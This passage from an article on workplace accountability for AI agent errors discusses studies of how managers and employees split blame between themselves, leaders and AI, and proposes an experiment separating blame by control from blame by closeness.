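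In the subgroup with AI on the chart, the "AI employee" label cut the managers' own share of accountability from 51 points to 42 and raised the AI's from 19 to 27, so they still held themselves more accountable than the AI. In interviews, some talked as if the agent were a colleague. Krass describes an organisation with an agent named Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" That question could lead someone to improve Kevin's instructions, but it could also lead people to forget who wrote them.

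Wiles suggested to the New York Times that managers might blame an AI employee's mistakes on the tech team, or on the executives who wanted AI employees. Her data don't support the suggestion about executives. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" label slightly lowered the leaders' share of the blame, from about 8 points to 5. The points moved mainly to the AI, which was least able to do anything about the errors afterwards.

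People seem more willing to blame AI once something has gone wrong. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Botsitting, botshitting, and the hidden human labor of AI at work*, surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on computers. When AI-generated work fails, 40% blame the AI and 29% blame themselves. And 28% admitted to blaming AI for mistakes they had made themselves. The true share could well be higher, since people don't like to admit this even in a survey.

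The survey was not an experiment, and its publisher, Glean, sells AI software for workplaces. Some of the 40% may have been right to blame the AI. Hinds and colleagues also found that heavy users of AI were 3.4 times as likely as light users to blame the tool, but heavy users have more chances to see it fail. Wiles's managers, by contrast, accepted most of the accountability for documents before anyone had suffered from the errors in them. If people accept responsibility more easily before a failure than after one, that is a practical reason to decide early who is responsible.

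The evidence so far shows that people consider who made an error when they assign blame, and that their own involvement affects their judgment. It is still unclear whether they give enough weight to control. An experiment could test this using the 85% discount. In every version, an employee writes the same faulty prompt. In half of them, the employee is at their desk watching the agent when the wrong price goes live, and in the other half the agent runs overnight. The experiment would also vary whether the employee can preview the price in advance or the risk team has switched previews off.

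Participants would divide 100 points of blame among the user, the manager, the risk team and the vendor. If they assign blame based on control, the user's share should fall sharply when there is no preview, and being at the desk should make little difference unless the user could have stopped the agent from there. If they assign it based on closeness, a user who was watching should get more blame even when they could do nothing. The experiment could measure each effect to within about four points, with 200 people for each of the four versions and answers that typically vary by about 30 points.

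The participants should include roughly equal numbers of employees who use agents, their managers and members of risk teams. If the three groups gave similar answers once they knew who could have prevented the error, most of the Wharton split would come from people imagining different incidents. If each group still blamed the others, more detail about the incident wouldn't be enough to make them agree.
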